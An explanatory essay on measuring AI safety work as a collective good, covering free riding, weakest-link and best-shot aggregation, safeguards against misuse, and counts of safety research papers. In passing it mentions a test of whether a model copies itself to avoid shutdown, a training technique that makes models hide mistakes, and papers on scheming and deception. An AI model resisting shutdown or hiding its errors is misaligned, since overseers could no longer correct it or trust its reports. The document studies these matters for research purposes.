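# Measuring how much AI safety work exists: indicators for a collective good

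## Why AI safety work is treated as a collective good, and what an indicator can show

AI safety work aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems, whether through accident, deliberate misuse or a system that its operators can no longer control. It includes research, such as working out how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and daily practice at the companies that run the models, such as closing the accounts of users who are planning a cyberattack. A ministry or foundation that funds such work will eventually want to know whether the world is doing more of it than last year and who is doing it, but there is no agreed way to find out.

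One reason is that the suppliers are so varied. Developers, meaning the organisations that train general-purpose AI models, employ their own safety staff. Universities and non-profit institutes publish research, several governments run institutes that test models, and philanthropic funders pay for work done by others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) has more than 100 contributors from most of these groups, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance and of the British, Korean and Japanese government institutes. Economists use the word provision for the total amount supplied by everyone, and no supplier can see that total from its own accounts.

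The other reason is that safety is a different kind of good from bread or cars, whose sales figures show how much people buy and what they will pay. Much safety work has no buyers in that sense, because the people it protects benefit whether they pay or not.

### Two properties of a collective good

Economists call a good of this kind a collective good or, more often, a public good. It is non-rival, meaning one person can use it without leaving less for others, and non-excludable, meaning its supplier cannot easily shut out people who do not pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* credits Paul Samuelson with the first criterion, in 1954, and Richard Musgrave with the second, in 1959. In its example, Bob pays for a streetlight. He cannot stop his neighbour Sally from walking home by it, and her use of it leaves him with as much light as before.

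Suppose a university team publishes a method for detecting when a language model is deceiving its users. One developer's use of the method doesn't prevent others from using it, and once the paper is public, the team cannot withhold the method from a developer that contributed nothing. Members of the public also benefit if fewer deceptive models reach them.

Both properties depend on circumstances. If a developer had invented the same method and kept it secret, it would still be non-rival but no longer open to all, and economists would call it a club good. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that the computing power, money and specialised staff used in safety research are all rival and excludable. A chip running one safety experiment, for example, is not available for another. The knowledge that comes out of the research, however,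 often has the character of a public good.

### Free riding, and how far it goes

Free riding means contributing less to a good because one can enjoy what others pay for. Suppose a safety project costs 10 and is worth 4 to each of five developers. Together they would receive benefits of 20, so the project would leave the group 10 better off. But a developer that funded it alone would spend 10 to receive 4, so none of them will fund it alone.

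One possible remedy is to split the cost five ways, so that each developer pays 2 and receives 4. The table below shows one developer's net result, depending on how many of the others pay. It assumes that those who pay share the cost equally and go ahead even if few others join.

| Number of other developers that pay | Net result if this developer pays | Net result if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0 |
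| 1 | −1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |

In every row the developer does better by keeping its money. If all five do so, the project never happens and each ends up with 0, when each could have had 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice for itself leaves all of them worse off. The assumption about commitment matters, because if three of the developers could sign a contract that bound each of them only if the other two signed, all three would come out slightly ahead, and the remaining two developers would benefit without paying.

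The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes the case in which incentives prevent a good from existing because nobody pays for it from the case in which some members of a group produce the good and others take advantage. Low figures throughout a table of safety spending by developer are therefore consistent with a free rider problem, even if no company in the table is benefiting from another's work.

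There are good reasons to think that much real safety work fits the example. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that exploratory safety research, like basic science, has fixed upfront costs and that much of its benefit goes to people outside the organisation that paid for it. It concludes that such research is probably in short supply. Similarly, in Tsoy's formal model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a company that supplies a language model to other firms may underinvest in safety because it does not receive the full value of what it spends.

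Developers would suffer from a disaster too, so one might fund safety work for its own benefit. If the project in the example were worth 12 to one of the five, that developer would fund it alone and still profit. Blomquist and colleagues allow for something like this among states, borrowing the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors with enough at stake to supply a public good regardless of what others do. But a private stake in avoiding disaster may not be enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two competing firms whose profits would end permanently in a disaster, and the risk of disaster grows as AI capabilities get further ahead of safety. If the risk rises in proportion to that gap, the firms could still end up racing even when safety progresses almost as fast as the maximum speed of development.

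Experiments suggest that the simple theory is too pessimistic. In a typical public goods game, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, each of a group of university students receives some money and decides privately how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. A purely self-interested player puts in nothing, but actual contributions usually come to between 40% and 60% of the amount that would be best for the group. They fall as the game goes on, though never to zero, and rise when players can talk face to face. Students playing for small sums are a poor guide to companies with shareholders, so these percentages cannot be applied to AI safety work. The results still cast doubt on the prediction that self-interest will reduce contributions to nothing. Theory gives a reason to expect too little safety work, but it cannot be used to calculate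 the shortfall, so someone has to count the work being done.

A funder's own contribution is also a poor measure of total provision, because it can displace contributions from others. Two studies of public radio found that each extra dollar from government reduced private giving by 12 to 19 cents. If the same happened with safety funding, a government that doubled its grants would overstate the growth in total provision by counting only its own spending.

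### Safety as a global public good

Blomquist and colleagues, sixteen researchers at institutions in Europe, China, the United States and elsewhere, apply the argument internationally. The harm from an unsafe system can cross borders, and so can the protection from a good safety measure, but whoever developed the measure bears the cost. States therefore face the same temptation as companies. They also worry that a rival will put the money it saves on safety into offensive capabilities.

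The paper is more cautious about the idea than its title might suggest. It compares four international statements from 2024 and finds that each defines the public good differently. The scientists who met in Venice as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety meant technical safety protocols and ways of verifying them. The Manhattan Declaration, which 21 researchers and policy specialists signed, concerned shared scientific knowledge. A Chinese report launched in Shanghai emphasized the capacity to govern AI, and a United Nations advisory body included institutions and infrastructure as well. These differences complicate measurement, because a count of published papers would capture a fair amount of the good that the Manhattan signatories had in mind but very little of the good described in the Shanghai report.

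Blomquist and colleagues also list difficulties with this framing. Calling safety a global responsibility can obscure the accountability of the few developers and states with the most power over it. Poorer countries may see safety requirements as an obstacle to their development, much as some saw emissions limits in climate negotiations. Companies may invest less in safety if everyone expects them to pay for the work and give away the results.

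The difficulty most relevant to counting safety work is what Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox": the same advance often improves both safety and capability. Research into a model's internal workings, for example, may help people oversee it and may also help them build a more powerful one. Blomquist and colleagues think some work can be separated fairly cleanly, such as tools for detecting harmful content, incident-response procedures and shutdown mechanisms. They place alignment research (making a system's behaviour match what people intend) and reliability improvements among the kinds of work that remain entangled with capability. A developer can exploit this overlap by describing capability work as safety work, a practice known as safety-washing. Blomquist and colleagues ask what metrics could distinguish real safety work from safety-washing, but leave the question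 open.

### From money spent to harm avoided

"Safety work" can mean research or safeguards, and it helps to separate the two before choosing a metric. Safety research produces knowledge for preventing harm from AI systems, although people disagree about what counts. Casper and colleagues, for instance, leave policy research out of their list of priorities. A safeguard is a measure that prevents, detects or limits harm and is in force at a developer or on a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives examples such as vetting users before granting access, continuously monitoring systems in use, and releasing a model in stages.

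Casper and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives for developers to adopt them. If they are right, the research literature could double in size without making the public any safer.

An indicator is a number or grade that stands in for something that nobody can observe directly. Indicators of safety work fall along a chain:

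- **Inputs** are what organisations spend, in money, staff time or computing power. An example is the number of people working full-time on safety at developers.
- **Outputs** are what the spending produces. An example is the number of safety papers that researchers publish in a year. Safeguards belong here as well, one step closer to the public than a paper is.
- **Outcomes** are the harm that the work avoids. An example is the number of serious AI incidents in a year, which should fall, other things being equal, if the work succeeds.

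Any step from inputs to avoided harm can fail. A large team may produce nothing useful, and a good paper may go unread. Avoided harm also leaves no record. A year without a disaster may be the result of strong safeguards, luck, or models that were never capable of causing one. Testing has the same problem on a smaller scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that when a red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) reports no risks, that does not mean the risks are low, since faults often escape detection. Inputs are usually the easiest to count but the furthest from the results a funder wants.

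### Validity and reliability

An indicator's validity is the degree to which it moves with the thing it is meant to measure. An indicator is reliable if two people applying the same rule to the same evidence get the same figure. An indicator can be reliable without being valid. If a developer renames its customer-support group the "safety operations team", careful analysts will all record the same increase in safety staff, even though the amount of safety work has not changed.

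In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) applies both tests to safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers state which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Her main case is the 2023 first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which she reads as a measuring instrument. Evaluators can't observe catastrophic risk directly, so they observe how a model performs on tasks related to, for example, biological weapons, and what a red team manages to make it do. The developer uses this evidence to assign the model to one of a series of AI Safety Levels, each with stricter precautions than the one below. The levels are valid if they reflect the real risk, and reliable if different evaluators would put the same model on the same level.

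Kasirzadeh doubts the validity in particular. The policy defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths, directly caused by a single AI model. Several models that each fall below the threshold might together exceed it, and a model might contribute to a disaster indirectly, through a long chain of events. Even consistent testing would miss both cases. Her criticism applies equally to a scoreboard that grades developers one at a time.

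### How much, and whether it is enough

Even a valid indicator of how much safety work is done can't show whether that amount is adequate, because adequacy also depends on the size of the danger. For example, safety staff could double in a year when the risks from new models quadrupled. Casper and colleagues come closer to addressing adequacy when they write that investment in AI capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts. Such a comparison is more informative than a headcount, but it doesn't show what the right ratio is. Safety might need less money than capabilities, or in some areas more.

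In the example of the five developers, the question had an answer because the project was worth exactly 4 to each of them, so the total value could be compared with the cost. In practice nobody knows these values, and a developer that expects to be charged in proportion to the value it reports has an incentive to report a low one. A good indicator can therefore show a funder that safety work grew by a tenth last year, but not whether it should have doubled.

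## Which safety work benefits everyone, and how separate efforts add up

The theory of collective goods describes only some safety work well. A company that guards its servers against thieves protects the public, but it would do so just to protect its own property. Adding up safety work therefore requires knowing who gains from each kind, and whether it makes sense to add the separate efforts together.

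### Five cases

| Safety work | Who benefits | Whom the supplier can exclude | What the developer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published alignment method | Developers able to apply it, their users and the public | Nobody, once the method is public | Reputation and a better product, though rivals get the method too |
| A shared test suite | Developers, customers and governments that compare models | Nobody if the questions are public, outsiders if they are secret | Cheaper testing |
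| A filter on one company's product | The company's customers and potential victims of misuse | Rivals from the filter, but no potential victim from the protection | Fewer scandals and lawsuits, at the price of some lost business |
| Protection of model weights against theft | The owner and potential victims of the thief | Nobody | A great deal, since rivals cannot copy the product |
| An unpublished internal finding | The company and its customers | Everyone else | A safer product than its rivals have, or silence about an embarrassing fault |

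A published method comes closest to the textbook case of a collective good, although not everyone who is free to read a paper can use it. Blomquist and colleagues note that specific institutions and regions hold most of the expertise needed to develop and apply safety knowledge. A company with two engineers may get nothing from a method that requires a large training run.

Blomquist and colleagues write that people can share open-source evaluation tools widely without reducing their value, though someone has to maintain them. But if one developer trains its model on the questions in a test suite, a high score stops being evidence of safety, which harms everyone who relied on the suite. The organisers can keep some questions secret, but then the suite becomes a club good.

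Suppose a company adds a filter that blocks requests for help in making a nerve agent. Competitors cannot use the filter, because it runs on the company's own servers. But the company cannot limit the protection to its own customers, because the people a nerve agent might kill could live anywhere. How much protection they get depends on whether the would-be poisoner can turn to another company's model. By contrast, a filter that stops a chatbot from insulting customers mostly benefits the company that runs it.

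A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. The developer has a strong reason to prevent theft, which could give a competitor an expensive product. But if a theft would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $5 billion, a developer that considers only its own losses will protect the weights as if $1 billion were at stake.

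The last case is the hardest to see from outside. Suppose a developer's staff discover that a common training technique makes models hide their mistakes. The developer can fix its own models and say nothing, while other companies that use the technique keep the fault. Blomquist and colleagues expect such secrecy to be temporary, arguing that advances in robustness or in interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) eventually influence practice across the field even if intellectual property law restricts them for a while. That is plausible for a method, since staff change jobs and rivals notice when a product improves, but less plausible for knowledge of a fault, which rivals can't observe.

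### Goods with private and public benefits

Most of the five cases benefit both the supplier and other people. Economists call such benefits joint products, and Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler developed a model of them in the 1980s. A supplier deciding whether to contribute compares the cost with its private benefit plus its share of the public benefit.

In the earlier example of five developers, the project cost 10 and was worth 4 to each of them, so none would fund it alone. Suppose the developer that funds it also gains 7 in sales because customers trust that developer more. It would then receive 11 for spending 10, so it would go ahead, and the other four would still get their 4 each without paying. If the extra sales were worth only 5, the developer would receive 9 and would not fund the project, even though the five together would receive 25 for a cost of 10.

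Private benefits also make free riding less attractive, because a developer that leaves safety work to a competitor also loses the extra sales to it. Sandler (2023), in *Global Public Goods*, recommends increasing such benefits to encourage countries to contribute, and gives NATO and United Nations peacekeeping as examples. A government could try this with AI developers, for example by buying only from those that meet a safety standard.

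Tsoy uses an economic model to derive how much firms would do, for profit alone, to prevent everyday errors such as toxic replies. One provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, for example travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency loses money or reputation from such an error, but in the basic version the provider loses nothing directly. The provider first decides how much safety training to pay for and then negotiates a fee with each firm. Each firm can add its own safety training before competing for customers.

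Write N for the amount of useful safety data behind a firm's chatbot. The firm chooses N to make the following sum as small as possible:

Ab/N^β + λN

The first term is the profit it loses to accidents. Here b measures how much accidents add to its costs when training is thin, β how fast more data reduces them, and A how strongly profit responds to costs. The second term is the price of the data, at λ per unit. The firm stops buying when another unit costs as much as it saves, which happens at

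N* = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

With β = 1, N* grows with the square root of b, so if a regulator's fines quadrupled b, the amount of safety data would double. The provider's data also counts towards N*, but at a discount because it fits each firm's business less closely. A firm therefore buys less data when the provider supplies more, but the total never falls.

Tsoy finds that competition generally pushes firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm that reduces its accident costs takes sales from its rivals, and it ignores their losses when deciding how much to invest. Tsoy's formulas imply, for instance, that five firms selling fairly similar products (0.5 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1) would aim for about 50% more safety data than would maximise the industry's profit, again with β = 1.

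The provider may instead buy too little data, since its fees recover only part of the value of its work. Suppose the firms still add their own data, and the provider must quadruple its data to double the benefit to a firm. If the provider captures half the gain from its work, it buys about a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry's profits. The firms would be willing to pay jointly for more, but they don't because each one negotiates separately. The industry therefore has a collective-action problem even before effects on the public are counted.

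The model contains no data on real companies, and Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. The model's main measure of welfare also leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, so a level of safety that exceeds what is best for the industry's profits may still not protect people enough. A rise in spending on well-behaved chatbots could therefore come entirely from competition for customers, and it would be poor evidence that anyone was doing more about catastrophic risks such as nerve agents.

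### When sharing can do harm

Safety research is non-rival only if no attackers use it. A paper on how to defeat a filter can help criminals get past it as well as help developers repair it, and a test of whether a model can explain how to make a biological weapon may itself contain the instructions. Research that makes a model more reliable also makes it more useful to people with bad intentions. On this view, some safety work ought to stay private, and a country or company that withholds it is not necessarily free riding.

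One reply from Blomquist and colleagues is to share the work that adds little capability, such as access controls, testing protocols, tools for auditing a model and the examples given earlier. Their own paper shows how hard it is to sort this work from the rest. They use interpretability as their example of work entangled with capability, but in their conclusions they list interpretability tools among the work that developers could credibly separate from it. They also place evaluation frameworks in both groups, depending on whether the frameworks require sophisticated AI reasoning. Safety benchmarks are similarly hard to classify if scores on them rise with general capability.

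The other reply is to control who learns what. Blomquist and colleagues suggest using trusted intermediaries, or selective disclosure that shares the main principles and methods but withholds sensitive details. A researcher who found a way around several companies' filters could tell those companies immediately and publish the general lesson after the filters were fixed. For a few months the finding would be a club good. This would disadvantage small developers outside the club, as well as independent researchers, who could not check the claim.

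These replies answer much of the objection, because a technique is separate from the protection it gives. People who never learn how a filter works still benefit from it. Blomquist and colleagues similarly say that entanglement with capability can compromise the public character of particular tools without necessarily compromising that of safety itself. But the objection does refute the assumption, implicit in a simple count of papers, that every publication adds to provision.

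### Sum, weakest link and best shot

An aggregation rule states how separate contributions combine into the amount that everyone receives. Economists traditionally added the contributions up, but Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that other rules fit some goods better. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone receives only as much as the smallest contribution provides. Hirshleifer's 1985 correction to that article, *From weakest-link to best-shot*, gives the formula as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is person i's contribution and X is the amount available to all. Under the best-shot rule, the largest contribution alone determines the amount, so X = max xᵢ.

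Hirshleifer illustrated the weakest link with a low-lying island called Anarchia, and Brooks retells the example in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. Each inhabitant builds a dyke along part of the coast, and the sea floods the whole island once it rises above the lowest dyke. Sandler's example of the best shot is diverting a comet. If one country succeeds, everyone is saved, and a second success would add nothing.

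The rule for how efforts add up also changes people's incentives. Brooks reproduces a textbook game in which two people can each contribute 1, and each receives 2 only if both contribute. Someone who expects the other to contribute gains 1 by contributing too and, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, gains nothing by free riding. But someone who contributes alone loses 1, so both may do nothing if neither trusts the other.

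Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, show that in larger groups too the weakest-link rule permits many stable outcomes, from no contributions up to the lowest level that any member would choose for itself. They report that experiments do not support the hope that people settle on the best of these outcomes. Their analysis gives a worse result for a rule just short of the strict weakest link. For example, if five identical developers each have 12 to spend, and each one's satisfaction equals the money it keeps multiplied by the common level of safety, each would contribute only 2, because a developer acting alone raises the common level by only about a fifth of what it adds. All would be better off if each contributed 6.

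Under the best-shot rule, one contributor does everything and the others contribute nothing. Cornes and Hartley give an example of two players who have 8 each and the same kind of preferences. One contributes 4 and ends with a satisfaction of 16, while the other contributes nothing and ends with 32. If the first player instead gives 4 to the second, the second contributes 6. The first then ends with 24 and the second with 36, so both are better off. By the same logic, a government about to start its own small safety laboratory might do more good by giving the money to the strongest existing team.

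Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested all three rules in laboratory games where players moved in turn. Their results strongly confirmed the prediction that free riding is lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule.

Brooks objects that the island is a bad example of the rule it is meant to illustrate, because a nervous owner can build a dyke around all of his land, including the side that faces his neighbour. If two people share a square island equally, a dyke around the nervous owner's half is as long as three sides of the island and keeps him dry whatever his neighbour does. The neighbour can then use the inner wall and needs to build only along his own coast, which is as long as two sides. Together they build five sides of dyke, when four would have been enough if they had cooperated.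 Similarly, a hospital that improves its own defences against AI-assisted hacking depends less on the most careless developer, but a world in which every hospital must do this may spend more on safety than one with careful developers.

Sandler lists further rules. In a weighted sum, some contributions count for more than others, as when countries differ in how much they can do to stop an Ebola outbreak. Under a threshold rule, nobody benefits until contributions pass a certain amount. Sandler's example is a tsunami early-warning system. Accident reporting among developers might work this way, since reports from two companies may be too few to reveal a pattern. The milder rules economists call weaker link and better shot lie between addition and the extremes of weakest link and best shot. Under weaker link, low contributors have the most influence on the total, but high ones still have some.

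Each rule suggests different policies. When contributions simply add up, Sandler expects underprovision, because one country's contribution is a perfect substitute for another's. Under the weakest-link rule, he recommends building up the capacity of those who cannot keep pace. Under the best-shot rule, he expects inequality to help, since a rich country can supply the good alone. *Public goods, group size, and provision aggregation* (Liu and Sandler, 2024) finds that the effect of group size on supply also depends on the rule.

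### One formula for all three rules

A single formula covers addition, the weakest link, the best shot and the cases between them:

Q = (Σ wᵢqᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here qᵢ is the contribution of developer i, wᵢ is its weight, and the weights sum to one. The exponent ρ determines whether low or high contributions matter more. At ρ = 1, Q is the weighted mean. Q approaches the smallest contribution as ρ → −∞ and the largest as ρ → +∞. The formula is undefined at ρ = 0, so one has to use its limit there.

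Cornes and Hartley use the same formula without requiring the weights to sum to one. If every weight is 1, then ρ = 1 gives a plain sum. A new developer with poor safeguards raises the sum but lowers the mean. A sum suits a quantity such as hours of research, but a mean is less misleading for the quality of safeguards.

Suppose five developers have safeguards with levels of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, where the level is the fraction of attempts at serious misuse that the safeguards block. Their shares of all usage are 30%, 30%, 20%, 15% and 5%. The table shows the total under several rules, and how it would change if the weakest or the strongest developer improved.

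| Rule | Total | If the weakest rises from 0.1 to 0.3 | If the strongest rises from 0.9 to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean with equal weights (ρ = 1) | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Mean weighted by usage (ρ = 1) | 0.735 | 0.745 | 0.765 |
| Weaker link with equal weights (ρ = −1) | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Weakest link (ρ → −∞) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Best shot (ρ → +∞) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The same five safeguards can thus score 0.1 or 0.9, depending on what we measure. If attackers chose developers at random, 60% of their attempts would fail. If they were spread across developers like ordinary users, 73.5% would fail. If every attacker found the weakest developer, only 10% would fail. The best safeguard scores 0.9, and all five developers could reach that level by copying it.

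Hirshleifer's correction also describes a way to express intermediate cases without an exponent. It ranks contributions from smallest to largest, multiplies each by the weight for its rank, and adds the results. With weights of 0.5, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05, the example comes to 0.375. This version may be easier to explain to a minister, who can see exactly how much the smallest contribution counts.

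### Which rule fits research

Blomquist and colleagues suggest that separate efforts add up differently for different kinds of safety work. They argue that fundamental advances, such as methods for proving mathematically that a system behaves as intended, depend on the single best effort (the "best shot"), while shared standards for assessing safety depend on combined effort. They treat basic monitoring as a weakest-link problem because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone.

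The best-shot model fits research on a single problem. If five teams publish methods for detecting deception, developers can all adopt the most accurate one, and the other four add little. But nobody knows beforehand which team will succeed. If each has an independent 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41% with five teams and 65% with ten. Additional teams are therefore worth having, even though each adds less than the one before.

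Results on different problems are more nearly additive, since a method for detecting deception does not replace a method for shutting down a faulty system. Research therefore best fits a best-shot rule within each problem, where the best result sets the level of progress, and a sum across problems. A count of papers will exaggerate progress if most of them address the same question. The best-shot rule also requires that others can use the best result, so an unpublished finding does not count, however good it is.

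### Which rule fits safeguards

For safeguards against deliberate misuse, a natural measure is the weakest link, meaning the least protected model that can do the dangerous task, because an attacker can choose which model to use. A terrorist blocked by one company's filter can try another company's model. Models that aren't capable enough to help him don't count, even if they have no safeguards.

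Open-weight models make this qualification important. Their developers publish the weights for anyone to download, so users can run them without a company's monitoring and can try to train the safeguards away. Strong filters on closed models can delay a determined attacker if the best open-weight model lags behind the best closed one, but they would do little if the two were always equally capable. One can measure the lag as the time between a closed model first reaching a given score on a test and an open-weight model matching it.

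In the example, suppose that the developers at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 all release models in January that could help someone make a weapon. The developer at 0.4 catches up after four months, and the developer at 0.1, which publishes its weights, catches up after nine. The lowest level among capable models is then 0.8 for four months, 0.4 for the next five and 0.1 for the last three, an average of 0.46 over the year. If the open-weight developer caught up after three months instead, the average would fall to 0.28. An index of safeguards that ignored the lag would not show this drop, because no company had weakened its safeguards.

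The lag between open-weight and closed models has to be measured on the relevant ability, because an open-weight model might match closed ones at answering exam questions but trail them at planning a long cyberattack, or the reverse. Theft removes the lag, since a stolen copy of the weights is immediately as capable as the original. Protecting weights therefore helps preserve the value of every other safeguard on closed models.

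Even among capable models, a strict minimum is probably too pessimistic. Some attackers don't know which model is easiest to abuse or lack the hardware to run a large one themselves, and potential victims can add defences of their own. This favours the weaker-link rule with a negative ρ, though nobody has yet estimated ρ for AI misuse. For accidents, a mean weighted by usage describes the risk better than the weakest link does, because the victims don't seek out the least safe model. Someone who receives dangerous medical advice from a chatbot, for example, was probably using a popular one.

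## What counts as safety research: the evidence from published papers

Published papers are the easiest output of safety research to count, because each has a date, a list of authors and usually an abstract. But someone still has to decide which papers are about safety. In three attempts, safety papers made up about 2%, 4% and 12% of the AI papers examined. The spread comes partly from different definitions of safety and partly from different choices about which papers to examine.

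### Narrow and broad definitions

Whether a paper counts as safety research depends on the definition. One paper shows that a credit-scoring system rejects more women than men with the same finances. Another finds stickers that make a car's camera system misread a stop sign as a speed limit sign. A third tests whether a language model will copy itself to another computer to avoid being shut down. All three count if safety research covers any way in which an AI system might fail or cause harm. If it covers only work to prevent catastrophes or the loss of human control over AI, only the third clearly counts.

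The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, deliberately chose a broad definition. Its *How we define AI safety* describes safety research as work "focused on ensuring that AI systems effectively perform their intended functions" while doing little unintended harm in real use. The definition covers robustness (working reliably under attack or in unfamiliar conditions), explainability, unwanted bias, and alignment with human values. It leaves out most research on privacy and public policy, as well as general improvements in accuracy. A method for making an AI system follow utilitarian values would probably count, but a paper arguing that utilitarianism is the best moral theory for AI developers probably wouldn't.

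Even this broad definition excludes some research on large-scale dangers. The harm has to follow directly from what a system does, so a paper on how widespread use of AI might eventually destabilise governments would not count.

An earlier, narrower study from the same university, Toner and Acharya's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022), considered only technical work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning (getting a system to learn what people want instead of giving it a fixed goal). *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) had a broader scope that included policy, privacy and the effects of products already on the market, such as addictive chatbots.

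*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 count of papers at the main machine learning conferences, sorts the papers into four classes. The first is safety in a fairly narrow sense, centred on advanced models and on systems that pursue the wrong goals. The second is fairness, the third covers topics such as truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI, and the fourth, general capabilities, covers everything else. Interpretability belongs to the safety class, so research on explaining models is split between the first and third classes.

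| Topic | Toner and Acharya | ETO | Strauss and colleagues | *How much of ML research is about AI safety* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that fool a model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explaining how a model works | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Unwanted bias | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Privacy | No | Mostly no | Yes | No category for it |
| Public policy | No | Rarely | Yes | Yes |

What counts as safety research also changes over time. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as a safety topic and is now a standard step in building chatbots. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which traces how research directions in the field arose, found 25 preprints on it in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. The conference count included 744 safety papers of all kinds in 2025. The two figures come from different collections, but they show how much including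 or excluding one technique could change a total.

### The counts

ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* found about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, or 2% of all AI research. Output more than quadrupled over the period, growing by 315%. A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023. Output grew by 312%, but the share was still about 2% because the rest of AI research was growing quickly too. Both counts cover only articles with an English title or abstract.

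ETO's *AI safety*, a later table on its website, covers 2019 to 2024. It lists 11,829 articles with an American author, 21% of the total, which implies roughly 56,000 articles in all. The previous release attributed 30% of its 45,000 articles, or about 13,500, to authors at American organisations. The American count should have risen when the later table dropped 2018 and added 2024, since that table shows American output growing by 66% between 2019 and 2024. The underlying records or the way ETO processes them must have changed, so comparing years within one release is safer than comparing releases.

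The conference count covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the most prestigious conferences in machine learning. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the title and abstract of each of the 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 and classified 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as safety research.

| Year | Safety share of papers | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
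| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The narrower definition produced a higher share than ETO's 2% mostly because the conference count includes later years. More than nine-tenths of the safety papers at the conferences date from 2024 or later. From 2019 to 2023, the conferences accepted 215 safety papers out of 22,661, or 0.9%, which is less than half of ETO's share for roughly the same years. Some of the remaining gap may also reflect differences between three selective conferences and the AI literature as a whole.

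The total depends heavily on two topics, interpretability with 657 safety papers and alignment training with 457. Blomquist and colleagues class both as entangled with capability, and a funder who excluded them for that reason would put safety's share of accepted papers at 2.2% instead of 4.2%. A funder interested only in systems that turn against their operators would find just 34 papers on scheming and deception and 9 on control, which aims to keep a system safe even if it is trying to cause harm. Together these make up 0.08% of accepted papers. However, each paper has only one topic label, so some relevant work will be under other headings, and the count excludes research that appears only in preprints, reports and blog posts.

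### What companies and universities study

Strauss and colleagues compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. They classed 1,178 (12%) of 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 as safety and reliability research. This share is high partly because their definition is broad and partly because they searched only for papers on language models and similar systems from institutions prominent in AI, which left out most of the literature that ETO includes.

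Strauss and colleagues found that safety research made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', after adjusting for how many of a paper's authors worked at each institution. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing, mostly before a model's release. Academics gave much more attention to ethics and bias.

They also searched the generative AI papers for words connected with particular risks after release, such as misinformation, medical use and persuasion. Only 4% of corporate papers and 6% of academic ones matched. Universities published about 2.3 papers for every corporate one overall, but on misinformation they published 53 and companies published 8. On hallucinations and coding errors, the counts were 28 and 24. This is what we would expect from Tsoy's model, since companies lose customers over these errors, while the victims of misinformation are often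 people who have never used the company's product.

Keyword searches are imprecise, though. They would miss a paper about chatbots that flatter their users if its title and abstract used none of the chosen words. Many of the papers they do find are not about safety. Only 18% of those on finance, for example, also counted as safety and reliability research. The 4% and 6% are therefore rough measures of attention to these subjects, and companies may study them without publishing.

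*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) examines a sample of 59 OpenAI blog posts since 2016, 86 Anthropic posts since 2021 and 233 Google DeepMind papers since 2023, all from the companies' own websites. Finke used a language model to estimate from each title alone whether the work was about safety, capabilities or something else, then fitted a curve to each company's results over time. The safety share rose for OpenAI, rose slightly for DeepMind and fell for Anthropic.

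The fall at Anthropic is surprising for a company with a reputation for safety, but it may be an artefact. A reader of Finke's cross-posted version pointed out that Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research on a separate website that the search did not cover. Another noted that DeepMind publishes a lot of work on scientific applications, which lowers its safety share but isn't evidence of how it develops language models. Finke also warns that a blog post on a company's front page and a paper in an index represent very different amounts of work. The samples are also small. If half of OpenAI's 59 posts were about safety, the margin of error at 90% confidence would be about 11 percentage points for the whole decade and much wider for any one year.

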